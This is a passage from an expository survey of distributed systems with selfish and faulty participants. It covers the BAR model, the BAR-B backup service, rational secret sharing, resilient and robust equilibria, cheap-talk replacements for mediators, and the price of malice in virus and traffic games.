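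Silence is harder to deal with because it leaves no evidence. If Ana complains that Ben's computer never answered, Ben can say that it never received a request, and nobody else can tell who is right. The protocol therefore lets Ana's computer refuse service to Ben's without proving anything. Each node keeps a queue of messages for every other node, with gaps for the replies it expects. While a node waits for the next expected reply from another, it ignores that node's other messages and sends it nothing more.

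A single refusal can cut a node off from the service if faulty nodes also ignore it. In a group of 11, a node needs responses from seven of the other ten to add an entry to the shared record. If one node refuses to respond because a message was withheld from it, and three faulty nodes also fail to respond, only six are left. For a rational node, saving one message is not worth the risk of losing access.

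Nodes also publish lists of members that have stopped responding to them. Once f + 1 different nodes have listed a member, everyone treats it as faulty, because at least one of those nodes must be non-faulty. Eliaz requires f + 1 objectors for the same reason.

Some deviations are hard to prove because the protocol allows more than one action. For example, if the timeout notice described earlier were shorter than the request it replaces, a selfish owner could send it every time. Aiyer and colleagues make the notice as long as the longest possible request, so that sending it wrongly saves no bandwidth. They use the same idea when a node has to report which others are up to date. The node sends one digit for every member, because a lazy node could shorten a list.

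Even with cost balancing, a node can gain by waiting, because a delay might let it avoid sending a message. Each node therefore records which nodes' timeout messages arrive much too early or too late by its own clock. When its turn comes to propose an entry, it publishes these names with its proposal. Each named node must then send an extra message, called a penance, to everyone except the accuser. The penance exists only to outweigh what a node could save through bad timing.

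The accuser does not receive the penance, because receiving messages uses resources and a node might otherwise avoid reporting anyone to save them. Faulty nodes can make false accusations, but the protocol limits how much extra work these cause. Aiyer and colleagues similarly ensure that members don't save resources by withholding proofs of misbehaviour. Members must regularly submit either a proof or a statement that they have none, and sending the statement takes at least as many resources as sending a proof.

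### The backup service

The prototype, called BAR-B, has three layers. In the bottom layer, all the nodes keep identical copies of a shared record and process the same commands in the same order, so together they behave like one trustworthy computer even though no single node is trustworthy. The group could store all the backups in this record, but every node would then hold a copy of everything, so 100 MB of backups would take up 10 GB across 100 nodes.

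The second layer therefore assigns work to individual nodes and uses the shared record as a witness. If Ana's computer sends a request to Ben's through the witness and no answer arrives in time, the witness certifies that Ben's computer failed to respond. Sending large files through the witness would be slow, so Ana's computer first registers only a summary of the request and then contacts Ben's directly. If Ben's computer does not answer, the full request goes through the witness, which uses more of Ben's resources than answering directly would have. In a test with a 2 MB file, this shortcut reduced storage time by 40 per cent and network traffic by a factor of five.

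The top layer handles the backups. A member's computer compresses and encrypts a file, divides it into pieces and sends them to other members, who return signed receipts. Each receipt is valid for 30 days, after which the file's owner has to renew it. When the owner asks for a piece, the member storing it must return it or prove that it no longer has to, for instance because the receipt has expired. Members also audit one another by comparing lists of receipts, which reveals anyone using more than their share of space. Members are expelled for any proven misbehaviour.

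Aiyer and colleagues ran the service on 11 computers. The shared record could process about 15 requests a second. Backing up 100 MB to the ten other nodes took 219 seconds, retrieving it took 90 seconds, and recovering it after a disk failure took just under six minutes. This was fast enough for backups, but protecting against selfishness slowed the system down. Agreeing on an entry took almost 60 milliseconds with five nodes and 175 with 23, while a well-known protocol that handles only faults took 15 milliseconds on less powerful machines.

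The paper also reports that BAR-B's members can recover their data if three nodes fail, because files are encoded so that any seven of their ten pieces are enough to reconstruct them. The experiments did not test this by disabling three nodes, but they did include a node that delayed its proposals just long enough to avoid a timeout. Under a conventional protocol, such a node could stay in charge and slow down the whole system. In BAR-B, the slowdown ended when the node's turn did.

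The experiments therefore show that the service is practical, but not how real owners would behave. The argument that owners would follow the protocol rests on a mathematical proof, which depends on the five assumptions. Aiyer and colleagues prefer a proof because testing a protocol against known tricks gives little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

### A broadcast protocol that fails when everyone is lazy

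This machinery is needed only if existing fault-tolerant protocols cannot handle selfish nodes. Aiyer and colleagues had argued that they cannot, but nobody had documented a case in which selfishness led to a wrong result. *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) documented one in a classic broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong. In this protocol, a leader sends a value to all the other nodes, and every working node must reach the same result, either the leader's value or the verdict "sender faulty".

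The leader signs the value and sends it to everyone. Any node that receives a new value adds its own signature and forwards the message to every node that has not yet signed it. So if a faulty leader sends a value to only some nodes, the value still reaches the rest. After f + 1 rounds, a node that has received exactly one value accepts it. If it has received none or several, it concludes that the leader is faulty.

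Forwarding uses bandwidth, so a selfish node would like to do less of it. Suppose there are seven nodes, of which up to two may be faulty. A node that receives the leader's value should forward it to the other five, but a lazy node forwards it to only two. Those two and the leader then have the value, and at least one of the three must be working and will send it to everybody. The group still reaches agreement, and the lazy node saves three messages. Clement and colleagues prove that a single lazy node never endangers the result. A node therefore benefits from being lazy when the others follow the protocol, so following the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

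But every rational node can reason this way. Suppose the leader is lazy too and sends its value to only three nodes, two of which are faulty and stay silent. The third is working but lazy, and happens to forward the value only to the same two faulty nodes. The other three working nodes never receive it and conclude that the leader is faulty, while the leader and the third node accept the value. The working nodes have failed to agree, even though the protocol was supposed to tolerate two faulty nodes.

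Clement and colleagues repair the protocol using the tools described above. In their version, Just TRB, each node sends every other node exactly two messages per broadcast, using dummy messages when it has nothing to forward. This makes it easy to detect a node that sends too few, and the node that should have received the missing messages stops dealing with the offender. Whenever that node is the leader, the offender receives nothing from it and has to send a penance to every node the offender still deals with.

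Sending the penances takes just enough work to cancel out the savings. With seven nodes taking turns as leader, a full cycle has seven broadcasts, and each node sends 14 messages to each of the six others, or 84 in total. A node that drops one of the others saves 14 messages, but it must then send a penance to each of the remaining five. Each penance takes as much work to send as 2.8 ordinary messages, so the five together add back the equivalent of 14. The work per penance rises with every further node dropped, so the total stays equivalent to 84 messages unless the node drops everybody and gives up most of the benefits.

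Clement and colleagues prove that following Just TRB is a Nash equilibrium for nodes that prepare for the worst, as long as the service is valuable enough. In this example, the benefit to a node of getting its own value accepted once and taking part in six more agreements must at least equal the burden of 84 messages. Otherwise, the node might prefer to drop out.

### Making use of honest nodes

Both BAR-B and Just TRB make rational nodes behave exactly like honest ones. This simplifies the analysis, but it limits the protocol to tasks that a selfish node would be willing to do. Martin (2007), who had helped to develop the early protocols, criticises this feature in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*. He points out that it limits a service as much as if every member were selfish, even when many members are unselfish and would gladly do more.

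His alternative uses the broader standard of BAR tolerance. The designer gives every node a suggested protocol but also specifies a "rational envelope", a set of protocols that rational nodes may follow instead. A rational node must never gain by leaving the envelope, whatever the other rational nodes choose within it, and the service must remain correct whichever of these protocols they choose. The designer then needs to predict only the range of things selfish nodes might do, rather than their exact behavior.

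Martin applies this to a broadcast protocol in which f + 2 nodes do most of the forwarding. Each node reports whether it is busy or idle, and forwarding takes much less effort for idle nodes. Nobody can check these reports, so selfish owners will always claim their nodes are busy. The envelope allows this lie. Suppose one node may be faulty, so the protocol needs three relays. If three honest nodes report being idle, they become the relays and the busy nodes have less to do. If every node claims to be busy, the forwarding rotates among all of them, and the broadcast still works.

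Under this arrangement, people who answer truthfully do more work than those who lie, but the system stays correct even if they stop doing the extra work. *How to Leverage Altruism* (Martin and Alvisi, 2007), a short position paper, describes such protocols as degrading gracefully. If no honest nodes are left, the service works about as well as one designed for selfish nodes.

### Is a best response to every fault too much to ask?

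In Eliaz's equilibrium, unlike in the BAR protocols, an agent who follows the instructions will never regret it, even after learning who was faulty and what they did. Wong, Clement and colleagues (2011), in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, call this property regret freedom and argue that it is unattainable in many distributed systems. Several of them helped develop the BAR model.

Their main result applies to any system where nodes must communicate to get something done, sending messages uses resources, and the system is meant to work despite some faults. They also assume that a node can't prove on its own that it sent a message. In any useful protocol, some node has to send the first message. If the recipient has already crashed, that message uses bandwidth and has no effect, so the sender would have been better off not sending it. Following the protocol was therefore not the best response to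 this fault. Because any recipient might have crashed, the only protocol that is a best response to every possible fault is one in which no node sends any messages.

Wong and colleagues then ask whether a weaker version of regret freedom could work. If nodes knew in advance which others were faulty, they would have to exclude them completely. They could still regret doing so, because a faulty node's response might have been worth more than the effort of contacting it. If nodes instead knew how faulty nodes would behave but not which ones were faulty, the original argument would still apply whenever they expected those nodes to crash at the start.

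The result rules out applying Eliaz's equilibrium to services where bandwidth matters. His theorem still holds in its own setting, where agents report to a reliable planner and sending a report uses no resources. The result doesn't apply to the BAR protocols, because they only require nodes to do as well as possible in the worst case. A node might have done better by not contacting a crashed computer, but it couldn't have known this at the time.

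Wong and colleagues call this weaker approach "regret-braving", because nodes act on their expectations about faults and accept that these may be wrong. They illustrate it with a repeated game in which a node benefits in a round only if enough others send it a message. Under the proposed strategy, a node keeps sending messages to every node that has always reciprocated, but stops sending to anyone once more than f different nodes have ignored it.

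With ten nodes, two of which may be faulty, each node needs messages from seven others. Suppose that nodes do not collude and that they value a benefit in the next round at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Under the condition that Wong and colleagues derive, the strategy is an equilibrium for nodes that assume the worst if the benefit per round is at least 31 times the cost of a message. A node that considers ignoring another has to assume that the two faulty nodes are ignoring that same node. The ignored node would then receive only six messages, and cooperation would collapse.

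Few people are this pessimistic, so Wong and colleagues also consider nodes that estimate how likely faults are. In the same example, suppose each node believes that exactly two of the others are faulty and that each of these has a 10 per cent chance of crashing in any round. Their condition now requires a benefit of about 17,500 times the cost of a message. They did not try to find the lowest sufficient benefit, so the real requirement may be far lower. But it makes sense that nodes need a larger benefit to cooperate when they think crashes are rare. The strategy lets two nodes stay silent without punishment, which protects the group from faults but also gives selfish nodes some room to cheat, and nodes that expect few crashes will worry less about using that room.

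The choice of expectations therefore matters a great deal, and Wong and colleagues do not claim to have found the right ones. They stress that expectations only affect whether rational nodes cooperate. The protocol must still produce correct results whatever up to f faulty nodes do. But it can guarantee this only while the rational nodes follow it, so a designer who misjudges what those nodes expect may lose the guarantee.

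### Blockchains with rational and faulty validators

Blockchains have given researchers a new reason to study systems with both selfish and broken nodes. A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers maintain together, much like the shared record in BAR-B. The computers that check and approve new entries, called validators, often belong to strangers, and a validator may be able to make money by approving conflicting payments.

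Research was slow to model self-interested individuals alongside faulty ones. According to *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (2019), one earlier analysis of Bitcoin modelled a game between only two players, the protocol's designer and an attacker. The 2019 paper instead models individual participants who may be rational, meaning self-interested, and who operate among faulty ones. *Who Needs Consensus?* (2021) makes a similar change to payment systems that do not require everyone to agree on which transactions took place. Earlier versions assumed that every non-faulty participant would follow the protocol, which may be too much to expect of people with money at stake. The paper proposes a system, Hearsay, designed to tolerate both rational and faulty behaviour.

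*CoBRA* (2025) presents a protocol for confirming transactions on proof-of-stake blockchains, where validators must lock up some of their own coins as a deposit. The protocol allows for validators that are honest, faulty or rational. Users rely on some of the validators to tell them whether a payment has gone through, so a false confirmation could cost them money.

The deposit does part of what the trusted authority did in the backup service. In *CoBRA*'s basic model, the first block of the ledger lists the validators, and each locks up the same number of coins and has the same voting power. Someone who wants ten votes therefore needs ten deposits. This makes it expensive to join under many names, but unlike a university's ID system, it does not stop someone who can afford it.

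## What can be guaranteed when self-interested agents also collude?

Someone who can afford ten validators on a blockchain can make them act together, and people with separate interests can agree to cooperate. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent deviating alone. Under the BAR model, colluders count as faulty, so collusion quickly uses up the number of faults the model can tolerate. The alternative is to keep treating colluders as rational and require an equilibrium that no group of a given size wants to leave.

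### Resilience

In an example from Halpern, each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to 1 alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

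Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an equilibrium c-resilient if no coalition of up to c agents gains by deviating. A 1-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For larger coalitions, a weaker version of resilience rules out only deviations that benefit every member, while the stronger version, which the paper uses, rules out any deviation that benefits even one member.

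The earlier second-price auction shows the difference. Anna values the good at 10, Ben at 8 and Carla at 5. If Ben agrees to bid nothing, Anna pays 5 instead of 8, so her gain rises from 2 to 5. Ben gains nothing, and since only one bidder can win, no coalition can make all its members better off. Truthful bidding is therefore resilient in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one. The stronger version is safer if Anna can pay Ben for his help. Abraham and colleagues also had in mind coalitions that one member controls, for example by threatening the others or hijacking their computers.

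Colluders can also share information. Suppose an agent can either pass and gain 1, or guess another agent's secret bit, gaining 5 if the guess is right and losing 5 if it is wrong. The agent will pass if it doesn't know the bit, but will guess if the other agent reveals it. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) therefore lets coalition members talk privately before and while they deviate.

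### Immunity and robustness

Resilience concerns only what deviators gain, so a second property, immunity, covers the harm they do to everyone else. A set of strategies is f-immune if no group of up to f agents can make any other agent worse off by deviating. In Halpern's bargaining game, everyone staying at the table is resilient to coalitions of every size but not 1-immune, because if one person leaves, the others lose everything.

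A (c, f)-robust equilibrium combines the two properties. Let σ be the recommended strategies and uᵢ agent i's expected payoff. In the 2007 definition, σ is (c, f)-robust if it meets two conditions:

- For every set T of up to f agents, every strategy τ they might use, and every agent i outside T, uᵢ(σ₋T, τ_T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).
- For every such T and every separate coalition C of up to c agents, no joint deviation τ gives uᵢ(σ₋(C∪T), τ_(C∪T)) > uᵢ(σ₋T, τ_T) for every i in C.

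The subscript −T means that everyone outside T follows the recommendation. The right-hand side of the second condition is what the coalition's members would have got if they had followed it too, given what the faulty agents do. So the coalition must have no reason to deviate whatever the faulty agents do, even if they help the coalition. This is more demanding than requiring resilience and immunity separately. But the guarantee covers only one coalition at a time, as *Gamu Blue* (2024) makes explicit in restating the definition, so it may not hold when two rival groups deviate at once.

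Eliaz's fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium corresponds to the second condition with c = 1. It protects agents' incentives, while immunity protects their payoffs, and neither implies the other. When Carla wrongly bids 12 in the auction, truthful bidding is still Anna's best choice, but her gain falls from 2 to 0, so truthful bidding is not 1-immune. The opposite can happen in a shop where each assistant earns 2 by working. If one assistant leaves the till open by mistake, another can earn 3 by emptying it. The others would still earn 2 by working, so working is 1-immune, but it is no longer their best choice.

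Eliaz's outcome guarantee sometimes provides immunity as well. If the social choice rule accepts only one outcome, faulty agents cannot hurt anyone through the result. If the rule accepts several, they may be able to replace one with another that some agents like less.

Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium need not exist unless c = 1 and f = 0, in which case it is a Nash equilibrium. Some authors have relaxed the definition. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013), for example, uses a graded form of immunity with an extra parameter, which reduces to the original when the parameter is zero.

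### Why selfish agents withhold their part of a secret

Much of this theory grew out of a problem in cryptography. In Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, a dealer divides a secret among n agents so that any m of them can recover it, but fewer than m learn nothing. The dealer hides the secret in a curve. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that three business partners, Lea, Max and Nora, must all cooperate to recover it. The dealer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives the partners its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Three points determine a parabola, so the partners can work out the secret by pooling their shares. (Real schemes use a finite number system, in which two shares give no hint at all.)

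Cryptographers traditionally assumed that enough agents would be good and send their shares. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if everyone is selfish. They assumed that each agent mainly wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it. If everyone is supposed to send their share at the same moment, Lea's choice can't affect what Max and Nora send. If they both send theirs, she learns the secret whether or not she sends hers, and withholding it makes her the only one who knows the secret. If either of them doesn't send a share, she learns nothing whatever she does. So neither she nor the others have a reason to send their shares.

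If any two of the three shares were enough, everyone sending would be a Nash equilibrium, because one agent could not keep the secret from the others by withholding its share. But withholding would never be worse for Lea, and it would be better for her if Max were the only other agent to send his share, because he would then not learn the secret. This means that withholding weakly dominates sending, so Halpern and Teague look for equilibria that survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies.

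Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows when the last one is. Nobody has a reason to send useful information in the last round, because there is no later cooperation to protect. The second-to-last round then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. The full proof is much harder, because the argument for removing one strategy may depend on others that earlier steps have already removed. Halpern and Teague still prove that no protocol with a known time limit works under their standard. They note that the result does not extend to every refinement of Nash equilibrium. It fails for trembling-hand equilibrium, in which agents allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes.

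### How randomised rounds help

Halpern and Teague solve this by keeping agents uncertain about which round will reveal the secret. In a simple version, each of the three partners tosses a coin and sends a share only if the coin lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If somebody had heads but sent nothing, the others stop for good. If nobody cheated but the secret is still unknown, the dealer issues fresh shares and they try again.

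Suppose Lea gets heads and considers withholding her share. With probability 1/4, Max and Nora both have heads and she alone learns the secret; otherwise, they catch her and nobody learns it. If learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 1 to her, and nobody learning it is worth 0, she gains by cheating only if learning it alone is worth more than 4.

This version fails if exactly two coins land heads, because the partner with tails receives both of the other shares and learns the secret alone, without having cheated. In the corrected protocol, the partners first exchange scrambled information that tells them whether the number of heads is odd, but not who has them. Lea sends her share only if she has heads and the number is odd. When it is odd, either all three partners have heads and everyone learns the secret, or only one does and sends a single share, which is not enough for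 anyone to learn it.

If Lea should send her share, the other two agents' coins show either two heads or two tails. With fair coins these are equally likely, so cheating succeeds half the time and benefits her if sole ownership of the secret is worth more than 2. If the coins land heads only a quarter of the time, the chance that cheating succeeds falls to 1/10, and sole ownership would have to be worth more than 10. But then all three coins land heads in only one attempt out of 64, and by Halpern and Teague's formula the protocol takes 320 rounds on average instead of 40. The designer also has to know roughly how much each agent would value being the only one with the secret.

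Abraham and colleagues extended this idea to coalitions. In their protocol, the agents repeatedly receive fresh shares of either the real secret or a dummy value, and cannot tell which until they pool the shares. A coalition that withholds shares will probably do so in a dummy round, after which the others stop. If all n shares are needed, even n − 1 colluders cannot tell the rounds apart on their own. With cryptography, the agents can run this protocol without outside help once the dealer has issued the original shares. The equilibrium is then approximate, because a deviator has a small chance of breaking the encryption and so might gain a tiny amount.

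### Choosing a threshold for both colluders and faults

Requiring all n shares protects against large coalitions, but a single faulty agent can then prevent everyone from reconstructing the secret. A lower threshold tolerates more faults but allows a smaller coalition to reconstruct the secret.

In a group of ten agents with up to two colluders and one faulty agent, the faulty agent may give its share to the colluders, so three shares must not be enough to recover the secret. The threshold must therefore be at least four, so the secret lies on a cubic curve. If all three of these agents lie about their shares, the other seven shares still fit the correct curve. No other cubic can fit seven of the ten shares, because any two groups of seven have at least four members in common, and four points determine a cubic. The honest agents can therefore recover the secret without knowing who lied. With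 only nine agents, six shares would be correct, but two groups of six may have only three members in common, so a false curve might fit equally well. In general, this method requires n > 3c + 3f.

Fewer agents are needed if they can punish liars. With eight agents and the same threshold, they could accept only a curve that fits at least seven of the eight shares. If only the faulty agent lies, the true curve still fits the other seven. If the two colluders lie as well, there may be no curve that fits seven shares, but they cannot get a false one accepted, because it would fit at most six: the three false shares and three of the five honest ones. The honest agents would notice and stop cooperating, which is enough to deter rational colluders if they don't know whether the round was real. It would not deter a faulty agent, whose lies the others must still correct, so the condition falls only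 to n > 2c + 3f.

### How a few honest agents can help many selfish ones

The protocols described so far need the agents to send their shares simultaneously. On an ordinary broadcast channel, one agent sends at a time and the others can wait. If 50 shares are needed to recover the secret, an agent who waits until 49 others have sent theirs can combine those shares with their own, learn the secret and send nothing.

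*Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) solves this problem by assuming that a few agents are honest. In its protocol, agents send their shares in turn. If any of the first 49 refuses, all the agents after the forty-ninth are supposed to refuse too. A selfish agent among the first 49 therefore has a good reason to send its share, provided that an honest agent is likely to come later. If the first 49 all send their shares, the honest agent will add a fiftieth and everyone will learn the secret, even if the selfish agents who come later send nothing.

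The protocol needs very few honest agents. If ten out of 100 are honest and their positions are random, the chance that at least one comes after the first 49 is about 99.95 per cent. The agents don't need to know who is honest, and the protocol can run in two rounds. Ong and colleagues prove that it leads to a form of trembling-hand equilibrium. If all the non-honest agents may be malicious, a fair result requires an honest majority, because a malicious majority acts as a single opponent, while selfish agents will join a deviation only if it benefits them.

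This protocol depends more on honest agents than Martin's broadcast protocol does, which still works if every node is selfish. Its outcome depends on at least one honest agent speaking at the end. It also has little protection against faults, since a single faulty agent among the first 49 can stop the exchange by refusing to send a share.

### When can agents do without a mediator?

All of these problems would be easier with a mediator, a trusted party that receives private messages from the agents, applies a known rule and sends each agent a reply. The Byzantine generals problem becomes trivial, because the commander tells the mediator whether to attack and the mediator tells everyone else. In secret sharing, agents could give the mediator their shares and have it announce the secret only if everyone had contributed.

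Economists and cryptographers have both asked when agents can replace a mediator by talking among themselves, which economists call cheap talk. The conversation must lead to the same actions with the same probabilities as the mediator would, and following it must still be a robust equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues give the conditions for synchronous systems, where messages arrive on schedule. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) covers asynchronous systems, where messages may take arbitrarily long. The table applies each condition to ten agents with c = 2 and f = 1.

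| Condition | What else the agents need | Smallest n for c = 2, f = 1 | Are ten agents enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3c + 3f | Nothing | 10 | Yes |
| n > 2c + 3f | Known payoffs and a punishment | 8 | Yes |
| n > 2c + 2f | A broadcast channel; the result is approximate | 7 | Yes |
| n > c + 3f | Cryptography; the result is approximate | 6 | Yes |
| n > c + f | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure; the result is approximate | 4 | Yes |
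| n > 4c + 4f, asynchronous | Nothing | 13 | No |
| n > 3c + 4f, asynchronous | A punishment | 11 | No |

A punishment is an action by the remaining agents that leaves deviators worse off than they would be in equilibrium, such as ending the exchange of shares. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted record of which cryptographic key belongs to whom. The authority that controlled membership of the backup service provided something similar.

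If c = 0, the condition in the first row becomes n > 3f, the same as in the Byzantine generals problem. Without a punishment, each colluder raises the required number of agents by three, as a faulty agent does, so knowing that colluders are rational gives no advantage. With a punishment and known payoffs, each colluder raises it by two.

The punishment also affects how long the conversation takes. When n > 3c + 3f, the agents can finish within a fixed number of rounds. When n is between the first two bounds, Abraham and colleagues prove that some mediators cannot be replaced by any conversation of fixed length, even if a punishment is available. This holds even for three selfish agents with no faults or coalitions. Their proof uses a secret-sharing game. If the conversation has a fixed time limit, at some point an agent can deviate after getting all the information it needs, so the threat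 of punishment no longer deters it.

Asynchronous systems need more agents because nobody can tell a slow agent from a silent faulty one. With ten agents and three possible deviators, the others may have to finish after hearing from only seven, and three of those may be lying. Earlier work had shown that the bound of 4(c + f) is sufficient, and Geffner and Halpern prove that it is tight. With a punishment, ten agents are one too few, although in 2021 it was unknown whether the condition for that case could be improved.

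A tight bound means that, below it, some game with a mediator has a robust equilibrium that the agents cannot reproduce on their own. In other games, a group smaller than the bound may still do so.

### What changes if an organisation collects the reports?

A company that pays people to compare AI answers and collects their responses on its own server acts as the mediator. The raters don't need to simulate one, so the thresholds in the table don't apply, however many raters there are. But the theory assumes that the mediator faithfully applies its announced rule and has no interests of its own, and raters may not believe this about a company.

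The results above assume an equilibrium that is robust with a mediator and show when agents can preserve it without one. A mediator does not by itself make an equilibrium robust. For example, an auctioneer who collects sealed bids is a mediator, but truthful bidding in a second-price auction is neither 1-immune nor resilient to bidders who pay each other.

A mediator cannot always get truthful reports, even when nobody colludes. Suppose each agent has a private number, 0 or 1, and wants to know whether the total is odd, preferably without the others finding out. If one agent lies about its number, the mediator announces the wrong answer to everyone. The liar can reverse the answer to get the right one, while the others believe what they heard. Halpern and Teague compare this kind of problem to a senator asking colleagues how they intend to vote. The colleagues may vote differently from what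 they told the senator, but they can't misreport in the actual vote because whatever they say there counts as their vote.

*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies how to design a mediator that takes reports from several experts, who may collude, and recommends an action to a user. The experts know some fact about the world, but may prefer a different action from the one that is best for the user. The paper gives efficient algorithms for finding the recommendation rule that serves the user best while ensuring that groups of experts don't gain by misreporting and that the user has reason to follow the recommendation.

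How much the mediator can learn depends on the size of the coalition. If ten experts all know whether a product is good, and at most three are colluding or faulty, the mediator can go by the majority. The other seven outvote them, so lying has no effect. But if all ten earn a commission and can collude, they will all say the product is good whenever that leads to a sale, and the mediator learns no more from ten experts than it would from one.

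The majority rule works in the first case because all the experts know the same fact, so anyone who disagrees with the other seven must be wrong or lying. But raters who compare two AI answers may honestly prefer different ones. If three out of ten disagree with the rest, the company cannot tell from the votes alone whether the three are colluding, are careless or have different tastes.

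## How much harm do faulty agents cause once self-interested agents react to them?

Few of the systems people use have a fault-tolerant or robust equilibrium. In the rest, faulty agents can do harm, and self-interested agents may change their behaviour in response. Their reaction can make the harm worse, but in some games it leaves everyone better off than if no agent had been faulty.

### The price of malice

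Researchers measure the harm from selfishness with the price of anarchy, which is the agents' total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost they could achieve by cooperating. A value of 2 means selfishness can double the total cost.

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduces a similar measure for faulty agents, the price of malice. Let A(f) be the price of anarchy when f agents are faulty, counting only the costs of the others. The price of malice is A(f)/A(0). For a single network, this ratio compares the worst equilibrium with f faulty agents to the worst equilibrium with none. Faulty agents make things worse if the ratio is above 1 and better if it is below 1.

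If the price of anarchy is high, a designer can use taxes or payments to make selfish agents cooperate. But faulty agents do not respond to incentives, so if the price of malice is high, the designer often has to keep them out or at least limit their number.

### The virus game

Moscibroda and colleagues calculate the price of malice for a game about computer viruses. The computers form a grid, each connected to its immediate neighbours. Every owner decides whether to install antivirus software, which costs 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers it can reach. An owner whose computer catches it loses L.

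An unprotected computer in a connected group of k unprotected computers catches the virus with probability k/n, so its owner's expected loss is Lk/n. A selfish owner therefore installs the software if the group would otherwise have more than n/L members.

Suppose there are 110 computers in 11 rows and 10 columns, and L = 10. If every second column is protected, each unprotected column is a group of 11, and each computer in it has an expected loss of 10 × 11/110 = 1. This equals the price of the software, so the owners have no reason to install it. An owner in a protected column has no reason to remove it, because the computer would then belong to a group of at least 12 and have an expected loss of more than 1. The layout is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 110.

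The owners could lower their total cost to about 73 by protecting every third row and every third column, which would leave unprotected groups of at most four computers. But this isn't an equilibrium, because an owner whose computer separates two groups of four could remove the software and face an expected loss of only 0.82.

Now suppose some owners in the protected columns falsely say they have installed the software, and the others believe them. One such computer connects two unprotected columns into a group of 23, which raises the expected loss of the 22 selfish owners in it from 1 to about 2.1. The table shows what happens if each additional faulty computer connects another column to the group.

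| Faulty computers | Spent on software | Expected losses from the virus | Total cost to the other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 1 | 54 | 79 | 133 |
| 2 | 53 | 127 | 180 |
| 3 | 52 | 199 | 251 |
| 4 | 51 | 295 | 346 |

Each faulty computer does more harm than the one before, because a larger group is more likely to catch the virus and has more members to infect. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, the price of malice in such grids grows like 1 + f²/L + f³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish owners. When f is small compared with s, the harm grows roughly with the square of f. Once f reaches L/2 − 1, which is four in the example, the faulty computers can connect all the unprotected columns, and the price of malice is on the order of L.

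Faulty owners can also keep the others from reaching an equilibrium. On some networks, one faulty owner can do this by repeatedly announcing a switch between protected and unprotected, and two are enough on any network.

These results assume a fixed network, but a designer who can choose the connections may do better. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows that, in a related model where each node chooses its own defence, a suitable network can remove the losses caused by this decentralisation even when some nodes are Byzantine.

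### When fear makes selfish agents behave better

The owners in the table don't know that any computers are faulty. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider owners who know how many computers are faulty but not which ones. They assume that each of these owners, like the rational nodes in the BAR model, prepares for the worst case, in which the faulty computers are wherever they would hurt that owner most.

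With one faulty computer in the example, the owners in an unprotected column have to allow for being in a group of 23, so some of them will want the software. In one new equilibrium, the owner of the middle computer in each of these columns also buys the software, which divides the column into two groups of five. The faulty computer can connect at most two of these groups, so the largest possible group has 11 computers. The unprotected owners expect to lose at most 1, so they have no reason to buy the software.

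Even if the faulty computer is where it does the most damage, the total cost to the other 109 owners is about 87, compared with 133 when nobody suspected a fault and 110 when there was no fault. Other equilibria may be worse than 87, but none can cost these owners more than 109 in total, because each can limit their own cost to 1 by installing the software.

Fear helps here because each installation also protects the neighbours, a benefit that selfish owners normally ignore. Moscibroda and colleagues call the inverse of the price of malice the fear factor, and prove that in this game it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. They don't show that fear ever reduces costs by that much.

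The result also depends on how pessimistic the owners are. Each assumes the faulty computers are placed to hurt them in particular, which can't be true for every owner at once. Moscibroda and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink if owners know more about where the faulty computers are.

### Malicious drivers who speed up traffic

Malicious agents can improve the result even without such pessimism. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) describes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can also inspect. Inspecting lowers the payoff of the player who does it and of anyone who defects. A selfish player would not inspect, but a malicious one will in order to hurt the others, who then do better to cooperate. With suitable payoffs, the selfish players' gain can be arbitrarily large.

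Their main results concern road traffic. Most drivers take the quickest route, but a malicious player controls a small share ε of the traffic and sends it wherever it delays the others most. Babaioff and colleagues define the price of malice differently from Moscibroda and colleagues, whose two worst cases may come from different networks. They compare the same network with and without malicious traffic. If D(ε) is the delay of the ordinary drivers, the price of malice is the limit of

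(D(ε) − D(0)) / (εD(0))

as ε approaches 0. A price of 9 means that when the malicious player controls 1 per cent of the traffic, the delay rises by about 9 per cent. A negative price means that the delay falls, which they call a windfall of malice.

Suppose there are ten parallel roads on which delay is proportional to traffic, and links between them let a malicious driver travel along all ten in one trip. The price of malice is then 9, because a malicious driver adds to the traffic on every road, while an ordinary driver adds to it on only one.

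They also construct a network with a negative price. Its main route has three stages: a first road, a choice of two middle roads, and a last road. In the simplest case, delay is proportional to traffic, and each stage takes half an hour when everyone uses the main route and divides equally between the middle roads. Two bypasses each take an hour regardless of traffic. One replaces the first two stages, and the other replaces the last two. With no malicious traffic, everyone takes the main route and the trip takes 1.5 hours.

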